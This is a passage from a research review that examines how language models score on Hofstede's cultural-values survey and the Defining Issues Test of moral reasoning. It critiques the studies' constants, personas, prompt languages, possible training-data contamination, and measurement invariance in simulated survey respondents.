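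| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | −9% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 19% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 11% | 7% | 105% |

Luther and Brown concluded that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could adapt to Chinese culture and that GPT-5 could not. Measured by share, however, GPT-5 responds the most of all the models. When asked in English to answer as a Chinese person, it scores −6 on individualism and −8.75 on indulgence, while China's published scores are 20 and 24. Both scores move in the right direction but go too far. Measured only by distance from China's scores, this overshoot counts as a failure to adapt.

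GPT-5 would be a poor substitute for Chinese respondents. Its Chinese persona scores 51 points higher than its American persona on uncertainty avoidance, but China scores 16 points lower than the United States. Its discrepancy is above 100 per cent, which means that two personas with identical scores would have matched the human difference better.

### Is the default American?

Only some of these studies measured a model's default answers. Cao and colleagues and *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* always named a nationality in the prompt, so their American results show only which culture a model imitates best.

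*LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that models' answers leaned towards those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan across its prompts. This finding comes from the World Values Survey questions, because finding the nearest country on the VSM would have required the constants. In the human data, Germans, Dutch people and Americans answer these questions similarly, and Japanese people's answers are fairly close. A model that resembles one of these countries will therefore resemble the others too. If a study compares such a model with only the United States and China, it will look American.

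Without a persona, for example, JEV's English scores were 61.5 points from the average of its American personas and 111 from that of its Saudi personas. But nearly all of the 61.5 points lay in directions unrelated to the difference between the two nationalities. JEV's default is therefore closer to the American personas than to the Saudi ones, but it isn't especially American. In one request format, which described the respondent in the third person in Arabic, the default was midway between the two.

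The studies disagree most about GPT-4. Masoud and colleagues and Luther and Brown both found that it matched China better than the United States, while *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that it behaved much like the nine other models. Masoud and colleagues' ranking result is weak, as explained above, and Luther and Brown's distances depend on their constants, so the two studies together provide little evidence that GPT-4 leans towards China.

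The studies agree more on how bland the models' answers are. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on social tolerance, including homosexuality. The neutral answers fit the middling scores in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* and the small differences between nationalities in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*.

### Prompt language or persona?

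Naming a nationality in the prompt usually brings a model's scores closer to that country's than prompting in its language does. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, changing the language altered the VSM answers more than naming a nationality did. The average coefficient of variation across countries (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.21 for local languages without a nationality and 0.15 for English prompts with one. But the correlations showed that much of the extra variation had little to do with the countries' values.

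Luther and Brown similarly found that switching from English to Chinese cut the six models' total distance to China by 15 per cent, while staying in English and asking the models to answer as a Chinese person cut it by 30 per cent. Doing both cut it by only 22 per cent. These figures depend on the constants, but the shares in the table above do not, and all six are higher in English. The oddest result is that, of all 36 combinations of model and prompt, DeepSeek-V3 answering in Chinese as a Chinese person came closest to the United States, at 63.25 points.

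For JEV, the share fell from 87 per cent in English to 62 per cent in Arabic. To find out why, Asseri and Asseri combined English instructions and personas with Arabic questions, and the other way round. Putting the questions in Arabic lowered the share by 29.5 points on average, while putting the instructions and persona in Arabic lowered it by only 3.9. Two statements stood out: that organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses, and that employees should never break the rules. In English, the Saudi personas agreed with both more strongly than the American ones did. In Arabic, the gap disappeared for the first and nearly did for the second. Asseri and Asseri used only one Arabic translation, so the cause could be its wording instead of the language itself.

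Switching JEV from English to Arabic without a persona was even less effective. It moved the scores in the Saudi direction on only one of six dimensions in the main format, and on three or four in the other formats. This casts doubt on studies that use a language to represent a country, including the first half of Masoud and colleagues' test.

Cao and colleagues found the opposite with the ChatGPT of early 2023. For all four countries they tested in both languages, the correlation was higher in the local language, most strikingly for China, where it rose from −0.77 in English to 0.54 in Chinese. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* also reports that a country's own language usually helped, although English was the best single language on average. The results could differ because of the models or the measures, but no study has run the same comparison on old and new models.

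English personas may work well partly because they draw on stereotypes. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn report that Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering as a Dutch person, said it wanted to be a bike tour organiser and cycle past windmills and tulip fields. When answering as a Russian, Llama 3.1 sometimes began with "Comrade". If Hofstede's scores for a country agree with the stereotype, a model can do well on this test by repeating the stereotype.

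The amount of detail in a persona matters too. For JEV in English, the share was 96 per cent when the persona gave only a country and 85 per cent when it added gender and age. In Arabic it fell from 81 to 57 per cent. JEV's older Saudi personas scored 58 points lower than the young ones on individualism and 88 points lower on masculinity, which are larger gaps than any between the two nationalities. Studies that ask for "an average person" from a country therefore probably find larger national differences than they would with a realistic mix of personas.

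### Does the developer's country matter?

The VSM studies provide little evidence that Chinese companies' models have Chinese values. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, the five models from China matched the United States better than the five American models did, with both English and Chinese prompts. Luther and Brown found both DeepSeek models closer to the United States than to China with all six prompting methods. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found similar patterns in American, European and Chinese models.

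*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) measured Hofstede's dimensions with debate statements instead of the VSM and reached a different result. It prompted each model in its home language. Qwen's results were close to Chinese values on every dimension, but DeepSeek's were not, and DeepSeek had the highest indulgence of all the models.

The conflict between the results for Qwen is hard to dismiss, because three of the five Chinese models in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* were versions of Qwen. However, that study always told the model which nationality to adopt, and the debate study used different material. Qwen may express Chinese values when it judges arguments in Chinese but not when it fills in a questionnaire about an ideal job.

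## What have moral-reasoning scores of models shown?

Researchers have been giving the DIT to language models since 2023. GPT-3, the oldest model they tested, scored about the same as ranking the considerations at random. GPT-4 and several newer chatbots score at least as high as graduate students. It is much less clear how the models get these scores.

### The first tests

Han (2023), in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, gave ChatGPT the behavioral DIT, a short form of the test. It has three dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, with eight questions on each. Each question offers three reasons to choose from: one based on personal interest, one based on norms and one postconventional. The P-score is the percentage of postconventional choices. ChatGPT chose the postconventional reason on 11 of the 24 questions, for a P-score of 45.83.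 The average for 1,596 undergraduates was 52.61, which put ChatGPT at their 40th percentile.

Han concluded that ChatGPT's moral reasoning might be comparable to that of undergraduates. But random answers average 33.3 on this form, and they would score at least as high as ChatGPT's 45.83 about one time in seven. A single run is not enough to show that ChatGPT preferred principled reasons.

Han also asked ChatGPT about the Prisoner dilemma, in which a woman recognises an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life. ChatGPT first appealed to the law and said she should report him. After reading Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and listing its moral lessons, ChatGPT said she should not, and its reasons became postconventional. Han sees this as a sign of moral learning, but ChatGPT could equally have been following instructions, because the second prompt told it to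 take the lessons into account.

Tanmay and colleagues ran a much larger test in the same year. They tested seven models on five of the six DIT-1 dilemmas and four new ones, with 48 prompts for each. In one new dilemma, a software engineer named Timmy must choose between fixing a security bug and officiating at his best friend's wedding. In another, a landlord offers Rajesh, a teacher who eats meat, a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood if he keeps his diet secret.

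Random ranking would average 30.56 over these nine dilemmas. GPT-3 scored 29.84 and GPT-4 scored 55.68. The other five models scored in between, at about the level of college students and average adults. Only GPT-4 reached the range of 53 to 63 that Tanmay and colleagues quote for graduate students.

Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test on three of the models in Chinese, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Swahili (*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, 2024). They machine-translated the prompts and replies, and native speakers checked the prompts. GPT-4 scored lowest in Hindi, at 42.39. Llama2-Chat scored 48.90 in English and 30.25 in Swahili.

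ChatGPT's published score in Hindi, 25.63, is too low. ChatGPT had no result for the Prisoner dilemma, and the published average counts this as a zero by dividing the total for the other eight dilemmas by nine. Dividing by eight gives 28.8, which is still slightly below chance.

A model can score similarly in two languages and still make different decisions in them. GPT-4 scored 55.68 in English and 53.27 in Russian, yet its decisions differed most between these two languages.

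### Newer chatbots

*Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* reports DIT-2 scores for seven chatbots. Han and Chua tested four in the last week of August 2025, with ten complete runs of each. The most recent models with published DIT scores appear to be Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 5, both from August 2025.

| Chatbot | P and N2 in *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* | P and N2 in Han and Chua |
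|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 18 and 36.2 | |
| ChatGPT-4 | 44 and 46.5 | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44 and 55.1 | 59.4 and 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | | 63.8 and 64.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 and 71.1 | |
| Claude 4 | | 63.0 and 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | | 57.6 and 58.7 |
| Gemini | 58 and 52.1 | |
| Gemini Advanced | 64 and 60.3 | |
| Grok | 48 and 48.0 | |

The DIT-2 also sorts respondents into seven types. All forty of Han and Chua's runs were Type 7, which means a clear preference for postconventional considerations over the other two groupings. Newer models don't always score higher. Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 points below Claude 4, and DeepSeek-R1's English score of 35 is lower than every P-score in the table except ChatGPT-3.5's. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent alignment adjustments kept Claude 4.1's score down, but their data don't test this.

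They also calculated how many ranking points went to personal-interest considerations. They write that ChatGPT 5 scored higher on this than either Claude model, but their table shows it scored lower: 14.8 for ChatGPT 5, 18.8 for ChatGPT 4o, 20.6 for Claude 4 and 22.4 for Claude 4.1. Their pairwise comparisons agree with the table, so the sentence is almost certainly a mistake.

The two studies' P-scores for ChatGPT-4o differ by 15 points, more than twice the largest difference among the four chatbots that Han and Chua compared. The studies may have used different versions of the model or different prompts.

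### Beneath the averages

GPT-4's 55.68 is an average of nine very different scores. The table gives the English results of Khandelwal and colleagues for each dilemma.

| Dilemma | Random ranking | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz: steal a drug for a dying wife? | 25.0 | 64.0 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| Newspaper: stop a controversial student paper? | 25.0 | 87.1 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
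| Prisoner: report an escaped prisoner? | 25.0 | 30.7 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| Student: occupy a building in protest? | 33.3 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Webster: hire a minority worker despite local prejudice? | 33.3 | 39.8 | 22.1 | 28.1 |
| Timmy (new): wedding or security bug? | 33.3 | 67.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| Rajesh (new): rent the house in secret? | 33.3 | 41.2 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| Monica (new): give a friend undeserved first authorship? | 33.3 | 63.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
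| Auroria (new): share technology with a hostile neighbour? | 33.3 | 50.3 | 56.5 | 51.3 |
| **Average of the five original dilemmas** | 28.3 | 55.6 | 39.6 | 38.4 |
| **Average of the four new dilemmas** | 33.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 62.0 |

GPT-4 scored nearly the maximum of 90 for ranking postconventional considerations highly on the Newspaper dilemma, but only about six points above chance on the Prisoner and Webster dilemmas. The other two models scored below chance on both the Prisoner and Webster dilemmas. Khandelwal and colleagues report that the models mostly favoured considerations about maintaining norms in the Prisoner dilemma and about personal interest in the Webster dilemma.

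Leaving out the Prisoner dilemma raises every model's average. Llama2-Chat's rises from 48.90 to 52.85. GPT-3's rises from 29.84 to 31.20 but is still below the chance level, which rises from 30.56 to 31.25. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT scores 56.44 without the dilemma, which puts it in the graduate range, where Tanmay and colleagues found only GPT-4 when all the dilemmas were included.

The 2023 scores leave out a dilemma about a painkiller overdose because models refused to answer it. Developers had apparently taught them to avoid the subject. The DIT-2 has a similar dilemma, and all four chatbots in Han and Chua's 2025 study answered it. The scores from the two years therefore cover different moral issues.

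GPT-3's choices followed a pattern, although its average score looks like the result of random choices. As described earlier, it often chose the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content. With only one order, this pattern would have produced a score of at least 90 if the postconventional considerations were in positions 1, 3 and 5, and a score of 0 if they were all in even-numbered positions. Tanmay and colleagues used eight orders, which largely cancelled the effect.

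### Ten runs of one chatbot

The P-scores in Han and Chua's study have standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.9 points across repeated runs of the same model, compared with 21.7 among the undergraduates in Han's data. This doesn't mean that chatbots have more uniform moral views than students, because runs of one model are not separate respondents. To get a comparable human figure, one student would have to take the test ten times and forget it after each attempt.

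Confusing the spread between runs of a model with the spread between people makes small differences between models look very large. Claude 4 and Claude 4.1 differ by 5.4 points, which is about four times the typical run-to-run standard deviation of those two models. Human P-scores usually have a standard deviation of around 15, so the same difference between two people would be about a third of a standard deviation. The difference between the models may be real on these five dilemmas but is modest by human standards.

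Consistent runs also don't show how a model would do on other dilemmas. GPT-4's nine scores in the table above have a standard deviation of 17.3. If they are treated as a sample of the scores it would get on the dilemmas a researcher might have used, their average has a standard error of 5.8 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 42 to 69. That interval includes the whole graduate range and much of the 40–46 range for college students and average adults.

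Han and Chua's standard deviations also seem to contain an error. Each dilemma's score is a multiple of 10, so a run's average over five dilemmas must be a multiple of 2. Claude 4.1's reported mean of 57.6 and standard deviation of 1.14 cannot come from ten such averages, and neither can the figures for ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5. Some runs may have been incomplete, or the published deviations may be based on something other than ten runs.

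### Does GPT-4 reason like a graduate student?

Tanmay and colleagues had some grounds for the comparison, since GPT-4 scored 25 points above chance, followed a long set of instructions, and did as well on the new dilemmas as on the old ones. They suggested that its training might have included many examples of postconventional reasoning, or that the ability might have emerged without them. They also warned that known criticisms of the DIT give "enough reasons not to take the numbers at their face value".

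MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* has since repeated the claim, though under the heading "Surface Competence and Its Limits". Khandelwal and colleagues extend it to most of the languages they tested and add philosophers to the comparison, but they warn that letting GPT-4 make real ethical decisions could be very dangerous. However, GPT-4 reached the graduate-level range of 53 to 63 in only three of the six languages: English, Spanish and Russian.

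Even the range of typical P-scores for graduate-level participants is uncertain. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* puts it at 38.5 to 42.3. By that standard, GPT-4 would rank above graduate students even in Hindi.

If the range of 53 to 63 for graduate students is right, GPT-4's English score matches theirs. A researcher would have to rule out other ways of getting that score before saying that GPT-4 reasons like a graduate student.

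#### The test in the training data

The Heinz dilemma has been a standard example in psychology for decades, and discussions of it often explain which reasons Kohlberg placed at the highest stages. A model could learn from these discussions which reasons to rank first. Han assumed that ChatGPT's training text was general and not specifically about moral philosophy or psychology, but a large general collection would very probably include such discussions. Other tests share this problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which may be in newer models' training data.

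The University of Alabama sells the DIT, so the complete original dilemmas are harder to find online than the Heinz story. Tanmay and colleagues wrote four new dilemmas, partly to ensure that models hadn't seen them. GPT-4's lead over chance was somewhat smaller on the new dilemmas. It averaged 55.8 on them and 55.6 on the originals, but random ranking scores five points higher on the new ones.

ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat did far better on the new dilemmas than on the originals, so memorised answers can't explain most of their scores. GPT-4 beat them by about 16 points on the originals but did worse than both on the new ones, so its lead in the overall average comes entirely from the original dilemmas, which were decades old.

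The results in other languages fit this pattern. The next table gives averages of the scores that Khandelwal and colleagues published for each dilemma.

| Language | GPT-4, original dilemmas | GPT-4, new dilemmas | ChatGPT, original dilemmas | ChatGPT, new dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.6 | 55.8 | 39.6 | 58.7 |
| Spanish | 49.8 | 59.5 | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| Russian | 48.2 | 59.6 | 36.8 | 49.1 |
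| Chinese | 44.1 | 56.1 | 39.1 | 53.0 |
| Swahili | 42.9 | 53.0 | 30.0 | 50.5 |
| Hindi | 35.2 | 51.4 | incomplete | 31.4 |

In languages other than English, GPT-4 lost between 6 and 20 points on the original dilemmas, while its scores on the new ones stayed within about 4 points of the English average. This would be expected if GPT-4 had learned a lot from English discussions of the original dilemmas. Poor translation of those dilemmas is a less likely cause, because it should have affected ChatGPT's scores in the same way, but in Russian and Chinese ChatGPT lost more points on the new dilemmas.

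Still, nine dilemmas are very few, and much of GPT-4's drop comes from the Heinz dilemma, where its score fell from 64 in English to 27 in Hindi. The evidence makes it plausible that contamination raised GPT-4's English score somewhat, but does not prove it.

The new dilemmas no longer offer much protection against the possibility that later models saw the test in training, because Tanmay and colleagues printed all four in their 2023 paper, with the twelve considerations for each. The dilemmas that Han and Chua used are older, and the full text of the famine story has been in print since 1999.

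#### Recognising principled language

New stories rule out memorised answers to those stories, but a model may still recognise what kind of consideration each item represents. Some of the new items come close to restating Kohlberg's stages. One asks whether Timmy will get "a bonus or a promotion", another whether he should fulfil his "role and duty", and a third whether he should act on his "conscience and moral values of honesty and integrity". A reader who had just learned the six stages could sort these items without thinking about Timmy's problem.

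The DIT includes nonsense items to catch people who choose whatever sounds lofty, which would be the crudest version of the shortcut. Han and Chua's chatbots apparently avoided these items. Each chatbot's scores for personal interest, maintaining norms and postconventional thinking add up to exactly 100, so unless the scores were rescaled, no ranking points went to nonsense items. The results for the Prisoner and Webster dilemmas are also evidence against a simple rule of choosing the most principled-sounding item, though the principled items in those two dilemmas may just be harder to spot.

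The DIT gives respondents twelve considerations, whereas a person advising a friend has to notice what matters for themselves. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the evaluations they surveyed highlight the morally relevant features in advance. When Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, hid those features among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. A model with this weakness could still score high on the DIT, which doesn't test for it.

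#### Training that rewards such language

Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding replies that human or AI raters prefer. If raters like appeals to rights, dignity and fairness, models will learn to make them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* argues that this is the main reason models sound so principled and calls the result "moral ventriloquism".

The study used free-text answers, so the models had no list of considerations to choose from. The judge models placed 86 per cent of more than 600 responses at Stages 5 and 6, compared with the study's figure of about 20 per cent for human responses. Model size made little difference. Ministral 8B, the smallest of the 13 models, had a mean stage of 5.17, and the highest mean was 6.00. Asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher had no significant effect.

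These results show that models readily produce principled language, but they don't establish that the reward training is responsible. As a partial control, the study cites Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which used a sparser moral vocabulary and, according to the study, had a lower mean stage than general-purpose models. But the study's own table lists its mean stage as 5.33, compared with 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size. Another weakness is that the judges are language models with the same kind of training, so they may overrate principled language.

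GPT-3, which did not have this training, scored at chance, while its successors scored far higher. But GPT-3 also couldn't follow the full instructions, so its successors' higher scores could come from learning to prefer principles or from learning to take a test.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* concedes that its argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say. People also learn to value principled arguments, and their scores generally rise with education, so a preference isn't fake just because training produced it. The important question is whether the model also shows that preference outside the test.

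There is a little evidence that models' scores on the Defining Issues Test carry over to another moral-reasoning test. The seven chatbots in *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* also took the Intermediate Concepts Measure, which covers moral problems in a particular profession, in this case educational leadership. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.89, or 0.64 without ChatGPT-3.5, which did very badly on both. With so few chatbots, this is only suggestive. Better moral understanding would produce such a correlation, but so would greater general ability or a trained preference for principled answers.

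## Can a model's score be compared with human norms?

Most of the culture studies described earlier compare a model's score with a country's published score. The VSM's developers tell researchers not to make this comparison even with people's scores. The conditions in Geert Hofstede BV's *Research and VSM* allow academics to compare matched samples from two or more societies. Researchers may not use the survey to compare individuals, occupations or organisations, or to study one country without a comparison group.

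Hofstede and Minkov write in the VSM 2013 manual that a new sample's scores would be comparable to the original ones only if the sample matched the IBM employees in every relevant way, including the date of the survey. They consider such a match virtually impossible because IBM ran its surveys around 1970.

### Arab students and IBM employees

Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa gave the 1994 version of the survey, in Arabic, to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that the average scores differed from Hofstede's scores for the Arabic-speaking region, which came from 141 IBM employees surveyed between 1967 and 1973. In a 2013 reply, Hofstede called this comparing apples with oranges, and thought surprise would have been justified only if the scores had been similar.

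New samples may still reproduce the differences between countries. If students everywhere answer item 7, on being consulted by the boss, 0.4 steps higher than employees do, every country's power distance score rises by 14 points and the gaps between countries stay the same. The gaps change only if being a student has a larger effect in some countries than in others. Hofstede therefore compared the seven groups of students with each other rather than with the IBM scores. Syrian students scored highest on power distance and Egyptian students lowest.

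Studies disagree on how well Hofstede's country differences can be reproduced. Gerlach and Eriksson cite a 2012 meta-analysis in which later studies reproduced them fairly well, though less well over time. Many of those studies used other questionnaires, and studies that found something different may not have been published. In Gerlach and Eriksson's own data from 57 countries, the 2013 questions largely failed to reproduce the differences.

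The manual recommends 50 similar respondents per country and at least 20, because one unusual person can distort the average of a smaller sample. If a sample mixes different kinds of people, these numbers apply to each kind separately. Luther and Brown list ten countries as a further minimum, but the manual sets this minimum only for checking whether the items vary together across countries. With fewer countries, the researcher has to assume the survey is reliable or show that its scores predict something else.

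### Choosing the constant can choose the country

Hofstede and Minkov offer a method, which they call anchoring, for linking new countries to the old table. The new study has to include a matched sample from at least one country in the IBM set. The researcher then shifts all the new scores by the difference between that country's old and new scores.

A language model has no matched human group, so nothing determines the constant C. In an invented example, a model's power distance before adding C is 0 with no assigned nationality, −30 when it answers as an American, 5 as a Mexican and 20 as a Malaysian. One reasonable choice is to centre the range of scores on 50, much as Luther and Brown did. The midpoint of the range is −5, so C is 55. Another is to give the American persona the published American score of 40, which makes C 70.

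| | Scores centred on 50 (C = 55) | American persona set to 40 (C = 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score with no nationality | 55 | 70 |
| Distance from the United States (40) | **15** | 30 |
| Distance from Mexico (81) | 26 | **11** |
| Distance from Malaysia (104) | 49 | 34 |

With the same answers, the model scores closest to the United States under one choice of C and closest to Mexico under the other. If C were 100, it would score closest to Malaysia. Each of the six dimensions has its own constant, so an analyst could make any model match any country exactly by choosing the constants.

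The same thing happens with real data. The next table shows recalculated distances between the scores of Luther and Brown's six models, prompted in English with no nationality, and those of the United States and China. The last two columns use constants chosen so that the American or the Chinese persona's scores exactly match its country's published scores.

| Model | Distance from US / China, Luther and Brown's constants | American persona as anchor | Chinese persona as anchor |
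|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 192 / **128** | **80** / 157 | 332 / **141** |
| GPT-4o | **87** / 216 | **37** / 255 | 169 / **107** |
| GPT-4.1 | **155** / 240 | **75** / 190 | 280 / **195** |
| GPT-5 | **77** / 223 | **54** / 188 | **229** / 303 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | **69** / 299 | **65** / 251 | 182 / **170** |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | **76** / 245 | **100** / 193 | 220 / **178** |

All six models are closer to the United States with the American anchor, but five of them are closer to China with the Chinese anchor. Neither anchor is right, because a persona is not a matched sample of Americans or Chinese people, and each anchor tends to favour its own country. But the constants that Luther and Brown chose are no better justified. Only GPT-5 is closer to the United States in all three columns, so its American lean is the most credible.

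The human scores can change too. Geert Hofstede BV compares them to climate data and rarely updates them. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that also publishes country scores, revised its scores for individualism and long-term orientation in October 2023, using a 56-country study. The American individualism score fell sharply. The Culture Factor suggests that rising inequality may be one cause. It also suspects that the original score was too high, because the IBM sample was mostly white, while the new sample included other ethnic groups in line with the census.

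Luther and Brown calculated their distances with the old American score of 91. If the new score were 60, for example, GPT-5's distance from the United States would rise from 76.75 to 95.75, and its alignment would change from "strong" to "soft". A technical error also put older scores back on The Culture Factor's website for a week in March 2025. A study therefore needs to name the edition of the scores it used.

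### Do differences between personas avoid the problem?

Differences between personas, like rankings of countries on one dimension, don't depend on C. The personas are also better matched than any human samples, because their prompts differ only in the name of the country. This is probably the strongest argument for comparing models with Hofstede's scores, and it can be tested with Luther and Brown's data.

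| Dimension | United States minus China, published | The same difference in six models, English prompts | Models with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −40 | −82.5 to +4.25 | 4 of 6 |
| Individualism | +71 | +8.75 to +92.75 | 6 of 6 |
| Masculinity | −4 | −70 to +7 | 5 of 6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +16 | −51.25 to 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Long-term orientation | −61 | −22.25 to +21.75 | 3 of 6 |
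| Indulgence | +44 | +16.5 to +116.75 | 6 of 6 |

The models get the direction of the difference right in 24 of 36 cases, where guessing would get about 18. They do well on individualism and indulgence, but on uncertainty avoidance none gives the American persona the higher score. The differences vary so much in size that a correct direction is weak evidence of how well a model would stand in for real respondents.

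The published differences may also be the wrong target, since people's answers to the 2013 questions matched them poorly in Gerlach and Eriksson's data. The models that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested matched the published differences on individualism and indulgence much better than those people did when English prompts named a nationality. The two studies covered different countries, and a small set of very different countries can easily produce a higher correlation. But if models really match Hofstede's table better than people who answer the same questions, they are probably drawing on what others have written about national cultures, perhaps including Hofstede's own books. A model that perfectly imitated human respondents would then match the table less closely.

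Comparing personas also gives no information about a model's default answers. A researcher can work out which persona the default answers are closer to, as Asseri and Asseri did with JEV, but this only compares them with the model's own portrayals of the two countries.

### A country is not a large person

Hofstede and Minkov liken a country to a forest and its people to trees, and argue that a description of one does not suit the other. Their statistical reason is that two items can be related in one way across country averages and in the opposite way across individuals. The table gives invented answers from three people in each of three countries. A high answer to item 7 means that being consulted matters little, and a high answer to item 20 means that subordinates are often afraid to contradict their boss.

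| Country | Item 7, three people | Item 20, same three people | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 and 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 and 4 |

The country averages of the two items are perfectly correlated, so it makes sense to add the items into one power distance score for countries. Within each country, however, the people who see the most fear care the most about being consulted, and the correlation is perfectly negative. Across all nine people it is zero. The combined score would therefore describe individuals badly, even though it works well for countries.

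The level of analysis has mattered in practice. Hofstede (2019) recalls that the psychologist Michael Bond followed a suggestion to analyse survey data by country and found four dimensions, each correlated with one of Hofstede's.

Whether a model is more like a country or a person depends on the prompt. If the prompt gives no nationality, the model resembles a single respondent. If it is asked to answer as the average person from Mexico, its answers are closer to an estimate of a country average, and a researcher can analyse a set of such personas as a set of countries. If it is asked to answer as a 35-year-old Mexican accountant, it is imitating an individual, and the manual rules out scoring individuals. Comparing one model's default score with a national average therefore mixes the individual and country levels.

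### Does an item measure the same thing in a model?

The DIT avoids most of these difficulties, because its P-score has no free constant and its authors designed it for individuals. Both tests still depend on measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to the measured quality in the same way in models and people. Psychologists often describe an answer to an item like this:

x = τ + λη + e

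Here x is the answer and η is the quality the item is meant to measure. The loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on that quality, τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and e covers everything else. Psychologists distinguish three levels of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in both groups. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, and scalar invariance means that τ is equal too. Comparing two groups' averages requires all three.

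If a model rates being consulted half a step less important than a person with the same attitude to power would, its power distance score will be 17.5 points too high. When a researcher compares two personas of the same model, this kind of offset cancels if it is the same for both, but a difference in loadings does not.

Even surveys of people often lack measurement invariance. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, cite a study which found that the value scales of the World Values Survey lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They report better results for the value questions in the European Social Survey.

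#### An audit of 37 models

A researcher can't test invariance on one model giving its default answers, because the test needs respondents who differ. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) created such respondents using data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about work performance, work engagement and organisational change. They gave each of 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and job role, and had the model answer the questions as each employee.

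The audit combines five kinds of similarity to the human data into one score, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The audit also includes a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that copies how often people choose each option and how their answers are related. It scored 0.82 when fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees.

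The formula used human answers to the same questions, so a model that equals it has done quite well. The result also depends on how much each kind of similarity counts. With more weight on group differences and on how the scales affect each other, the best model scores 0.80 and the formula 0.70. Still, a researcher who already has answers from 163 people gains little by adding the model.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then checked whether the items group together in the models' answers as they do in human answers. They used a similarity index on which 1 is a perfect match and 0.85 is a common threshold. On the engagement questionnaire, the models averaged 0.86, but scrambling the items still gave an average of 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. On attitudes to change, only 16 models beat chance. The results were much better on the work performance questionnaire, where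 all 30 models with a usable solution beat chance.

This is evidence only about configural invariance, the weakest of the three levels. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also attempted a formal test of invariance, but left it out of their results because the statistical models did not reliably reach a solution.

Other comparisons suggest that the models' answers fit together too neatly.

| | People | Models |
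|---|---|---|
| Pairs of subscales that the answers fail to keep apart | 33% | 67% on average |
| Effect of attitudes to change on performance, by way of engagement | 0.16 | 0.42 (median) |
| Accuracy (R²) in predicting other people's performance scores, using a formula fitted to these answers | 0.28 | −0.14 on average |

A negative R² means the formula predicts worse than guessing the average. The audit also tested seven indirect effects that were absent in the human data, and four of them were significant in the models' combined answers. A simple classifier could distinguish every model's answers from human answers almost perfectly.

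The audit gives some support to comparing differences instead of levels. Changing only the job role in a profile, between manager and non-manager, moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average. The real difference between human managers and non-managers was 0.46. Changing the gender moved the answers by only 0.06, and the human data showed no reliable gender difference. These results come from one fairly small sample in one country, but comparing differences tests models as stand-ins for people more directly than comparing averages does.

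### Too little spread

Models also use less of the scale than people do. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, a real person's answers across the 68 questions had a standard deviation of 1.19 steps, compared with 0.79 for a simulated person's. Simulated people also differed less from one another than real people did, and for the typical model, the standard deviation of their answers to a single question was about half the human figure.

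A standard deviation that is too small makes differences between groups look larger than they are. For example, a difference of 0.3 steps is a fairly small effect of 0.3 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 1, but 0.6 standard deviations when it is 0.5.

A simple remedy is to raise the temperature, but this usually moves the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, propose a correction that leaves the average alone. If the model gives option k, with value r, a probability p, the new probability q is proportional to

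p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

T works like temperature and spreads out the answers. The second factor tilts the distribution towards higher or lower answers, and the researcher sets β to restore the original average. An invented example shows the effect with T = 2.

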